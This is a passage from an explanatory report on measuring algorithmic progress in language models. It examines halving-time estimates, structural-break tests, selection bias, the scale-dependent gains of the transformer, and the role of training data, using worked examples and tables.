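Ho and colleagues leave out post-training methods such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out intermediate steps), better fine-tuning and search over possible answers. Their tests would barely detect the effects of these methods anyway, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of an existing text, and the model can't work through a problem before each prediction. Reinforcement learning that makes a model better at mathematics could leave its perplexity on Wikipedia unchanged, or even make it worse.

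Estimates that include post-training can show much faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, halving every two to three months. It uses capability scores instead of loss and follows the most compute-efficient models instead of fitting all of them, so post-training is only one possible reason for the difference.

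### How far the transformer counts

The data certainly include transformers, but how much of the transformer's gain is in the halving time is less clear. The simplest way to estimate its effect is to subtract it. A halving time of 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings in nine years, and the transformer's 9.6-fold gain accounts for 3.3 of them. Without those, the halving time would have been about 9.7 months, or between 8.8 and 11.6 months across the 90% interval for the gain.

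This calculation assumes that the whole gain went into the trend, but the study's own division of credit suggests otherwise. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to split the improvement between pairs of models. Between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer, they attribute 83% of the improvement to more parameters and 18% to greater efficiency. As with the image models, the Shapley calculation includes dates and sizes but not architectures, so it doesn't measure the transformer's contribution. It does show that the main formula explains most of this step without treating the change of architecture as important.

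With a separate term for the transformer, the published coefficients imply a faster remaining trend, although the trend should slow if the original rate simply included the transformer's gain. The implied halving time falls from 8.7 months to 5.7 in the preprint, and from 6.6 months to 3.4 in the conference version. Adding the term also reduces the estimated benefit of more data, which makes every other improvement look larger when converted into compute. Ho and colleagues do not report these halving times, and they are unsuitable as estimates because the conference version's coefficients also imply that effective data grows 18-fold a year while effective parameters shrink by a third. But they are a reason not to subtract 23% from the published rate and treat the rest as progress without the transformer.

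Most likely, the eight-month figure includes some of the transformer's gain, though these data can't determine how much, and the rest appears as growth in compute. A forecaster who extends the figure should not add the transformer's past gain to it. Whether to add something for the next breakthrough is a separate question, because the formula doesn't estimate how often advances of that size occur, and the data include only one example, the transformer.

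## Could these methods detect a break in the trend?

The main formula for language models assumes a constant rate of progress, so its good fit is weak evidence that progress was smooth. Ho and colleagues also looked for a break directly, but they had too little data to rule out even a large one.

### A tenfold jump that looks like a steady trend

In an invented example, algorithmic efficiency doubles every year for ten years (a halving time of 12 months), and one breakthrough in year five multiplies it by a further ten. An analyst who doesn't know about the breakthrough fits a straight line to the logarithms of the eleven yearly values.

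| Year | True efficiency | Value on the fitted line | Line is off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 41 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 320 | 112 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 640 | 308 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 842 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 2,306 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 5,120 | 6,312 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 17,280 | 1.7 |

The slope of a least-squares line through these points is

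slope = Σ (year − 5) × log(efficiency) / Σ (year − 5)²

The denominator is 110. In base-10 logarithms, steady doubling contributes 0.301 to the slope. The breakthrough adds 1 to the logarithm in each of the six years from year five onwards. Those years lie 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years from the middle of the period, so the breakthrough contributes 15/110, or 0.136. The total slope is 0.437, and efficiency appears to grow 2.74-fold a year (10^0.437). The apparent halving time is 12 × 0.301/0.437, or 8.3 months instead of 12. (This is close to the published 8.4 months only because of the numbers chosen for the example.)

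Most analysts would call the line an excellent fit, since it explains 97% of the variation in the logarithms and is never off by more than a factor of about 2.9.

A jump changes the slope most when it comes in the middle of the period. The slope formula weights each point in proportion to its distance from the middle year, with negative weights before that year and positive weights after it. A jump in year five raises every point with a positive weight and none with a negative one. A jump in year ten raises only the last point. A jump in year one raises nearly every point, so most of its effect cancels. With a jump in either year one or year ten, the apparent growth is 2.22-fold a year and the halving time is 10.4 months.

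The mid-period jump even makes the line steeper than the true average growth rate. Efficiency grew 10,240-fold in ten years, an average of 2.52-fold a year, while the line rises 2.74-fold a year. Extending the line another ten years would give a gain of about 24,000-fold. The actual gain would be 1,024-fold without a second breakthrough and 10,240-fold with one.

### How much scatter real data contain

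Published results for language models are far noisier than the invented example. The preferred formula has an average squared error of 0.047, so its predictions of a model's loss are typically off by about 0.22. Ho and colleagues equate a year of algorithmic progress with a 10% fall in perplexity, or about 0.105 in loss, so a typical error equals about two years of progress. That is a factor of 8 or 9 in compute if the halving time is eight months, and about 17 if it is 6.1 months. The largest error in the example was only a factor of 2.9, so nobody could spot a jump like the example's by eye in the published data.

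With enough models, a statistical test might still detect a jump in efficiency. Suppose the jump is tenfold, each model's efficiency has a random error of about a factor of ten, and an analyst estimates a steady trend plus a jump in the middle. With one model a year for eleven years, the standard error of the estimated jump is a factor of 16, which is larger than the jump. With 231 models spread evenly over the same period, the standard error falls to a factor of 1.8, and the jump would stand out.

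The real dataset has about that many models, but the years before 2017 have the fewest. Prediction errors for models from the same paper also tend to be in the same direction. Ho and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.45 between these errors, so three models from one paper provide about as much information about the trend as 1.6 independent ones would. Later models are also usually bigger, so a sudden improvement in algorithms can look like a larger benefit from scale.

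### What economists' tests require

Economists have long faced the same problem with output and productivity. Their simplest tool is the Chow test, from 1960, which asks whether a relationship changed at a known date. Stata's *estat sbknown*, a manual entry for a widely used statistics program, sets it up as a regression with an indicator variable. For a trend in efficiency this would be

log(efficiency) = a + b × t + after × (c + d × t) + error

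Here t is the number of years since the suspected break, and "after" equals 0 before the break and 1 from then on. The coefficient c measures a level shift and d measures a slope change. If there was no break, both are zero, so the test is whether the estimates are too far from zero to be due to chance. In the invented example, with the break set at year five, c is exactly 1 (a tenfold jump) and d is 0.

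The Chow test needs a break date that the analyst chose without looking at the results, and enough data on both sides of it to estimate every coefficient that might have changed. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, distinguishes a full break, in which all coefficients may change, from a partial one, in which some stay fixed. The preferred formula for language models has ten coefficients, so testing for a full break in 2017 would mean estimating all ten from the few models published earlier. Testing for a partial break in only the two yearly coefficients would add just two more to estimate, but it would assume that the benefits of parameters and data stayed the same when the field changed architecture.

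If the date of a break is unknown, an analyst could try every year and report the one with the biggest difference. The ordinary threshold for significance would then produce too many false alarms, because the largest of many chance differences is often large. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) develops tests for one or more breaks at unknown dates. The procedure fits a separate relationship to each segment of the series and chooses the break dates that minimize the total squared error. Their companion paper, *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, describes an algorithm that finds these dates without trying every combination. The number of regressions it needs grows at most with the square of the number of observations, however many breaks there are.

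The search requires observations in date order and a reasonable number in every segment, so a break near the start or end of the record is hard to find. A break in 2017 would be hard to find in the language-model data because far fewer of the models come before that year than after it, even though it is in the middle of the period from 2012 to 2023.

Ignoring a break can also mislead an analyst about whether shocks to a series fade or last. If their effects are permanent, the series has a "unit root". In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) showed that standard tests can't reject a unit root, even with unlimited data, when a series fluctuates around a stable trend with one break. When he allowed for a level shift in 1929, he could reject a unit root for 11 of 14 long American economic series that earlier researchers had studied. He could also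 reject one for postwar American output when he allowed for a slope change in 1973.

Perron's result requires a long series and an analyst willing to treat the crash and the oil shock as outside events, separate from the process that produces ordinary fluctuations. Other economists objected that he had chosen the dates with hindsight and should have estimated them. The same objection applies to setting a break at 2017 because of the transformer. No test settles whether the transformer was an exceptional event to separate from the trend or a large example of what normally drives it.

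### The cut-off test for language models

Ho and colleagues compared halving times before and after the start of 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020. For each cut-off, they added a variable equal to 0 for earlier models and 1 for later ones. Median progress was faster after every cut-off, but usually only slightly, and the difference was very pronounced only for 2017. They conclude that there isn't strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but note that the test is statistically under-powered, so it could easily miss a real but smaller change.

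The 2017 result may not reflect the transformer's effect, even though researchers introduced the transformer that year. The dataset's earliest decoder-only transformer (the type behind the GPT models) dates from 2018. If such models caused the change, the difference should be at least as clear with a cut-off at the start of 2018, but it was only marginal there. The dataset also has few models from before 2017, which could have made the estimate for the earlier period unreliable. And testing five dates makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance.

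A further problem is that the test compares rates, whereas a breakthrough may change the level. The invented example shows what happens when an analyst fits separate lines before and after a cut-off:

| Later period begins in | Halving time before | Halving time after |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 12 months | 8.1 months |
| Year 4 | 12 months | 8.9 months |
| Year 5 (true date) | 12 months | 12 months |
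| Year 6 | 8.1 months | 12 months |
| Year 7 | 7.5 months | 12 months |

Suppose progress jumps once but its underlying rate stays constant, and we compare the rates before and after a cut-off date. A cut-off before the jump makes progress seem to speed up, and one after the jump makes it seem to slow down. If the cut-off is exactly at the jump, the two rates are identical and the comparison doesn't show the jump at all.

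If the analyst instead makes both periods share one starting level, the fit can represent the jump only as faster growth, and the apparent speedup is greatest at the true date. Ho and colleagues describe their test as one for a change in growth rates, but it's unclear from the published description which version they used. The single pronounced result could therefore reflect a lasting speedup, a one-time jump or noise.

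They also use the test to argue against the idea that the transformer was pivotal and later advances were smaller. Progress doesn't clearly slow after 2018, and if anything speeds up slightly. This is weak evidence against a huge jump followed by much slower progress, because a test that could miss a moderate speedup could also miss a moderate slowdown.

### Formulas that let scaling change

A breakthrough can also change how quickly loss falls as models and datasets grow, which depends on the scaling law's exponents on parameters and data. Ho and colleagues tried three variants of their preferred formula with different or changing exponents. They report that the preferred formula predicts held-out models best, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.91, but the variants do similarly well, typically scoring between 0.88 and 0.91.

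Their published errors actually favour two of the variants slightly. Lower numbers are better, and each is the best result across the six penalty settings:

| Formula | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Constant yearly progress, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.0438 |
| Constant yearly progress, with exponents that change over time | 0.0461 |
| Preferred formula, with constant yearly progress | 0.0468 |
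| Progress only through exponents that change over time | 0.0514 |
| No progress over time | 0.0629 |

The version with separate exponents for transformers beats the preferred formula at all six settings. Its 6% advantage is too small to establish that transformers scale differently, but the data clearly don't favour a smooth trend over a break between architectures.

The formulas differ even less in R². If an error of 0.047 corresponds to an R² of 0.91, the formula with no algorithmic progress still has an R² of about 0.88.

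Ho and colleagues conclude that progress through changing exponents was negligible, partly because the coefficients for it were tiny. That conclusion may partly result from their formula, which makes the exponents change with the logarithm of the year. If this is the calendar year, as their definition suggests, the logarithm rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so the exponents can change noticeably only if the coefficient is very large. Most of the fits penalise large coefficients. The version in which only the exponents change has an error of 0.0514 without a penalty, but about 0.063 or 0.064 with one, which is no better than assuming no progress.

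### A breakthrough that arrives gradually

All of these date-based tests assume that a breakthrough leaves a mark when researchers adopt it. An innovation whose benefit grows with compute might not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual way to measure progress, which divides capability by training compute and calls the result algorithmic efficiency, is wrong when innovations mainly help large training runs. It gives a deliberately extreme alternative:

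capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the state of algorithms. Suppose one invention raises A far above the training compute developers can yet afford. Measured efficiency, which is capability divided by T, equals T as long as T stays below A. If compute then doubles every six months, so does measured efficiency, even if nobody invents anything else. A chart would show years of smooth algorithmic progress from a single breakthrough, with no jump when the invention arrived. This measured progress would stop if developers stopped adding compute.

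Researchers need tests of old and new methods at several scales to distinguish this from a stream of small inventions, but published data rarely include such tests. In their 2025 study of benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues had too few starting models at different orders of magnitude of compute to analyse whether gains depended on scale. When they estimated progress directly from pairs of models with similar compute, their results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on their capability scale.

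### When developers differ

Differences between developers, which can bias the estimated rate, are another obstacle. Whitfill analyses the bias with a simplified scaling law that includes only data:

log L = constant − β × log D − β_year × (years elapsed) − β × ε

L is loss, D is the size of the dataset, and ε measures how much better a developer's algorithms are than the average for that date. Researchers can't observe ε, so the regression leaves it out, and the result can be written as

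estimated rate = (g − κ × m) / (1 + κ)

where g is the true yearly growth in efficiency and m is the yearly growth in dataset size. κ measures how closely better algorithms go with bigger datasets among models from the same date.

If better-funded labs have both better algorithms and bigger datasets, κ is positive and the estimated rate is too low. The estimate is too high only if κ is negative. Whitfill finds both cases plausible. Developers that are good at data engineering may also be good at algorithms, but a developer that can already beat its rivals with a modest dataset has less reason to collect a bigger one.

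The same bias could create an apparent break or hide a real one. In another invented example, efficiency grows by 45% a year and datasets by 50%. If κ is 0, the estimate is correct. If κ rises to 0.25, the estimate falls to 26%, and if κ drops to −0.2, the estimate rises to 69%. A change in developers' habits could therefore look like a slowdown or speedup even if the real pace stayed the same. If transformers led the developers with the best algorithms to use much more data after 2017, the estimates might show no sign of an accompanying speedup in algorithms.

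The formula also gives a reason to doubt that progress was nine times slower than the published rate. If selection explained the whole gap between the experimental exponent on data (0.37) and the study's own (0.04), κ would have to be about −0.89, meaning that a developer with ten times as much data would typically have algorithms nearly eight times less efficient. With the preprint's estimate of 0.9 for yearly growth in data efficiency, the true rate would then be negative if datasets grew by more than about 11% a year. They almost certainly grew faster, since language models' training corpora went from about a million words to hundreds of billions of tokens in this period. In this simplified model, selection may explain part of the gap in exponents, but probably not all of it.

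Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI. He still thinks required compute falls several-fold a year, because different methods give similar estimates and individual comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a two- to fivefold gain a year.

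Whitfill points out that the problem affects almost every estimate based on models that developers chose to train, so several of these estimates could agree because they share a bias. The comparison with GPT-3 is less exposed to this problem because it holds compute fixed. But it uses only a starting point and an end point about five years apart, so it can't show whether progress between them was steady.

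Ho's best guess is now that required compute falls tenfold each year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Using updated data, Epoch AI now gives a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the 2024 study. A change from threefold to sixfold progress a year would fit within either range.

Whitfill proposes experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves, so that developers' choices can't distort the result. If they can't run such experiments, researchers could look for an outside event that changed how much compute developers had without changing the quality of their algorithms. Ho and Whitfill also argued for experiments in a November 2025 essay for Epoch AI.

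## What is the language-model trend made of?

The eight-month halving time comes from a statistical fit, which can't identify the inventions behind it. To find them, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from small transformers and measured how much compute each one saves. They also trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage changes with scale. They conclude that most of the measured progress came from the switch to the transformer, which became more valuable as developers spent more on training.

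Gundlach and colleagues have revised their totals since the paper first appeared in November 2025. The first version accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and the latest version accounts for a 3,360-fold gain. The abstract published in 2026 with ICML, a machine learning conference, still gives the older figure.

### Small gains from individual changes

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, an easy target equivalent to a perplexity of about 200.

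| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main operation | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW (a rule for updating the network's weights) | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
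| Cosine learning rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is less than a factor of two, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four older components. Based on the separate ablations, the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

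They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The other parts don't suit the engine, so it would perform worse than it did in a Model T, and the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain, though, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to runs of several sizes, while individual training curves give 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

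Some advances were too hard to test at this scale, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They used a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, about 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives roughly 76, which is almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain.

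### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing factor could come from innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. To look for these, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million, all on the same collection of web text. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no amount of compute can remove, and fitted a curve to what was left:

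reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and a larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows. If two methods have the same α, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute to reach the same loss at every scale. If the newer method has a larger α, its compute-equivalent gain keeps growing with scale.

The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same α, but the LSTM's was clearly smaller. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer at a reducible loss of 3.4 (the earlier threshold of 5.3, minus 1.9), and 29 times as much at 2.5. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77 times for the training budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

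The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data is the other scale-dependent advance. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its gain instead of measuring it, by assuming that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and working out how much compute a developer would waste by following the older Kaplan rule. The two rules roughly agree at around 10^20 FLOP and diverge at larger budgets. At 2023 budgets the gain is 3.7-fold, more than twice the largest value in the conference version of the 2024 study.

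Together the gains at 2023 budgets are:

| Change | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by the older rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Older scaling rule to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Each share is the logarithm of one gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The transformer's share is 2.55/3.53, or 72%, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. The final 2.6 is roughly the 1.33 from the ablations multiplied by the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, so most of it comes from other papers.

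A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years means that required compute fell by a factor of 2.1 a year, halving about every 11 months. This total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues leave data and tokenizers out of the total, and the literature estimates for these would together contribute a factor of 4.8, closing most of that gap. But an eight-month halving time over the full eleven years would imply a gain of about 93,000-fold, which is 28 times the total.

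The Chinchilla gain may not belong in this comparison either, since it should mostly count as scaling under the 2024 formula. Without that factor of 3.7, the experiments account for only about a 900-fold gain.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose an old method's reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.06) and a new method's in proportion to C^(−0.09), where C is compute measured in multiples of the amount at which the two methods do equally well. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.5, because (C^1.5)^(−0.06) equals C^(−0.09). The gain is therefore C^1.5/C, or the square root of C. Suppose also that developers adopt the new method in year 0 and then quadruple their compute every year, without inventing anything else.

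| Year | Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 400 | 8,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 512,000 | 80 |
| 4 | 25,600 | 4,096,000 | 160 |

The gain doubles every year. An analyst who compares each year's best model with the old method will therefore find a smooth trend with a halving time of 12 months, even though the only invention came in year 0. If developers increased compute 16-fold a year, the halving time would drop to six months.

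Gundlach and colleagues think something like this happened. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's gain over the LSTM about 2.2 times as large. Training compute for notable models grows 4.2-fold a year in Epoch AI's trend, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at this pace the gain rises by 63% a year, equivalent to halving the compute needed every 17 months. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, writes in a summary that apparent algorithmic progress may come from growing compute rather than many small innovations.

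It is less clear that the published eight-month figure arose this way. A commenter on a blog post about the study points out that the data include many transformers of different sizes and dates. If a later transformer were no better than an earlier one with the same compute, a regression should in principle show no progress between them. But the main formula uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so some of the transformer's faster improvement with scale could show up as progress over time, because the largest transformers are also among the latest.

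The fits Ho and colleagues published suggest this is only part of the explanation. When they gave transformers separate exponents but allowed no progress over time, the average squared error was 0.057. Adding a yearly trend reduced it to 0.044. If the transformer and growing compute explained everything, the trend should have barely reduced the error. Something else was probably improving as well, though the trend could reflect many things, including better data.

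### Progress compared with what?

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of modern mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. These models become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM. But they are always twice as efficient as a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so the rate of progress relative to that baseline is zero.

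Both figures describe the same models. The first measures how much compute a developer would need if everyone still used LSTMs, and it can keep rising for as long as budgets do. The second is more relevant to a developer today, because forecasts usually start from current methods. An analyst could therefore correctly predict rapid progress relative to an LSTM even if new ideas did nothing to improve current models.

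The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have the same advantage at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. If these studies are right, mixture-of-experts models would also show progress against a dense transformer. Using 7 instead of 2 in the 2023 calculation would raise the total gain from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold and leave only about 3% of it to innovations that work equally well at every scale.

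Measured progress also depends on the level of compute. From the first version's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute followed its historical path (a halving time of about 7 months), but only 155-fold if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP (about 13 months). Even the 155-fold gain comes mostly from the switch to the transformer, so a developer who already had a transformer in 2018 and never increased its compute would have seen much less progress.

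### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The experiments were tiny, with the transformer runs using less than about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs, according to Epoch AI, less than 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, so the LSTM's slope is based on results spanning only about a factor of ten in compute. They then extended the curve by five orders of magnitude, to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, calls this extrapolation heroic.

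Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the gain. In the invented example, the gain grows as C^0.5. If the true exponent were 0.4, the estimate would be 3.2 times too high after five orders of magnitude. The paper's revision shows how sensitive the result is. Between the first version and the latest, the measured gain in small models rose from 6.28 to 7.9, but the extrapolated gain from the LSTM to the transformer fell from 725 to 352. The sensitivity checks in the latest version give wide ranges, including 485 to 35,860 and 17 to 2.16 million.

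A poorly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the transformer's gain. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate equally for both architectures and took the LSTM's other settings from a careful 2017 study. Unlike that study, they turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Even so, they found little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas many researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers. They acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long thought the optimizer SGD was much worse than the optimizer Adam for transformers, until better settings nearly closed the gap.

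*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a redesigned LSTM as competitive with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately excluded such later designs, which is reasonable for measuring what developers gained in 2017. But the 352-fold figure doesn't measure how far the field would have fallen behind without transformers, because researchers might have improved recurrent networks sooner.

Earlier experiments disagree about how much architecture affects how fast models improve with scale. One study of speech models found, as Gundlach and colleagues did, that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. In translation, another study found little difference in how several architectures, including a hybrid of LSTM and transformer, improved with more data. But Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which probably understates the transformer's advantage because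 much of its strength is in using long texts.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated the transformer's gain from the translation results in the paper that introduced it. In English-to-German translation, the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and outscored an ensemble of convolutional networks that used 23 times as much (7.7 × 10^19). (Sanderson and colleagues mislabel this comparison as English to French.) In English-to-French translation, the larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and scored about the same as an ensemble that used 52 times as much (1.2 × 10^21). Sanderson and colleagues therefore put the gain at 20-fold to 50-fold.

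That range lies between the 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in their smallest models and the 77 they extrapolate for 2017. Both ends of it may be generous, because an ensemble's compute covers several networks. Translation is also a different task from predicting web text. Still, the comparison gives some support to a growing gain up to about 10^19 FLOP. There is no such check for the remaining three orders of magnitude. (Gundlach and colleagues say that the 2024 study credits the transition with a 60-fold gain, but its separate transformer term gives only 9.6.)

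Sanderson and colleagues also divide innovations into those that help at every scale and those that mainly help large models. In their tests on two small GPT-style models, combining innovations of the first kind gave gains of up to 3.5. Innovations they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly level with the baseline. This fits scale dependence, but the models were too small to show whether these innovations eventually give a large advantage. Sanderson and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts models as scale-dependent, with a gain of about 7, which is another reason to doubt the fixed factor of 2.

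### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not compare training datasets. Models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss, because loss depends partly on how closely the training text resembles the test text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency, although one new dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain.

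Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this omission matters a great deal. His main example is Qwen3, a recent Chinese model. He says it has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all the difference to its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, material written by paid experts, and synthetic data generated by other models.

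Millidge acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence. The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 doesn't hold compute fixed, since a larger dataset takes more compute to train on. As a better test, he proposes training old and new architectures on both old and new data with the same compute. He expects most of the gain to come from the data.

In September 2026, Patel and Han ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

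At the largest budget, better data gave a 12-fold gain (1.51-fold a year) and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold a year). Patel and Han report that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores.

Measured in compute, however, the gains from the recipe and the data overlap substantially. Multiplying the two separate gains would give a 44-fold total, but when Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Data's share of that total depends on which change comes first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, changing the data first credits data with 92% of the total on a logarithmic scale, while changing the recipe first leaves data with 52%.

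Patel and Han warn that their results may not hold for frontier models. A small network has limited capacity, so removing poor text helps it a lot, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Many improvements to model recipes keep large training runs stable, and a small experiment measures little or none of that benefit. Both problems would make data look more important in this test than it is at the frontier.

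Some evidence suggests that data still matters in larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites three Nvidia runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The runs differed only in which filtered web dataset Nvidia used, and their average scores on ten tasks were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. That spread of about seven points is larger than the improvement from the paper's new architecture. But the results compare recent datasets with one another, and they don't show how much extra compute would make up the difference.

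### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts much of both arguments and concludes that there is little sign of continuing exponential improvement in learning algorithms. He thinks the transformer and the Chinchilla correction played a large role. Beyond those, he thinks improvements to the core algorithm have probably contributed less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He gets this rough estimate by multiplying a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, 1.5 for the small changes in the ablations, and 2 for newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

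Byrnes sorts the rest of the progress into four groups. The first is innovations that let models handle longer texts, which he thinks are very important but can't quantify. The second is better use of particular chips, which is limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. The third is better data, and the fourth is changes, such as reinforcement learning, that he doesn't think fit a single efficiency figure.

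Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic advances contributed about a fourfold gain a year. Byrnes's point about chips also bears on double counting. He imagines a company that buys more chips, which then have to exchange more data, so the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the 60%. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute, it counts the same improvement twice.

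Byrnes tests his breakdown on nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the reduction comprises 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of chips and 8-fold from data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, so on his figures training compute fell about 40-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Patel and Han's 15-fold gain over six years is equivalent to halving about every 18 months.

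The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because Byrnes chose his factors to see whether a plausible set could reach 600. He says he is far from an expert and has never trained a language model. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. A co-author replied that these techniques are important but fall outside the period the paper studies, which ends in mid-2023.

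### What each account leaves unexplained

Scale dependence explains how the LSTM-based rate can be fast when individual changes save so little compute. But if the switch from LSTMs to transformers is the only scale-dependent change, scale dependence can't explain why one transformer beats another that used the same compute, as gpt-oss-20b beats GPT-3. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho makes a similar point about the year before early 2026, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely reason.

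Data quality is a natural explanation for those cases, especially if developers train a model on the output of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, a compressed language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original model, so some of the apparent efficiency comes from compute counted elsewhere.

But better data explains the eight-month estimate less well. Byrnes points out that the estimate is based on perplexity on fixed texts, which better training data improves only slightly, whereas Patel and Han used benchmark questions. Their experiment also starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the switch to transformers was the largest advance since 2012. Ho adds that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very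 fast progress.

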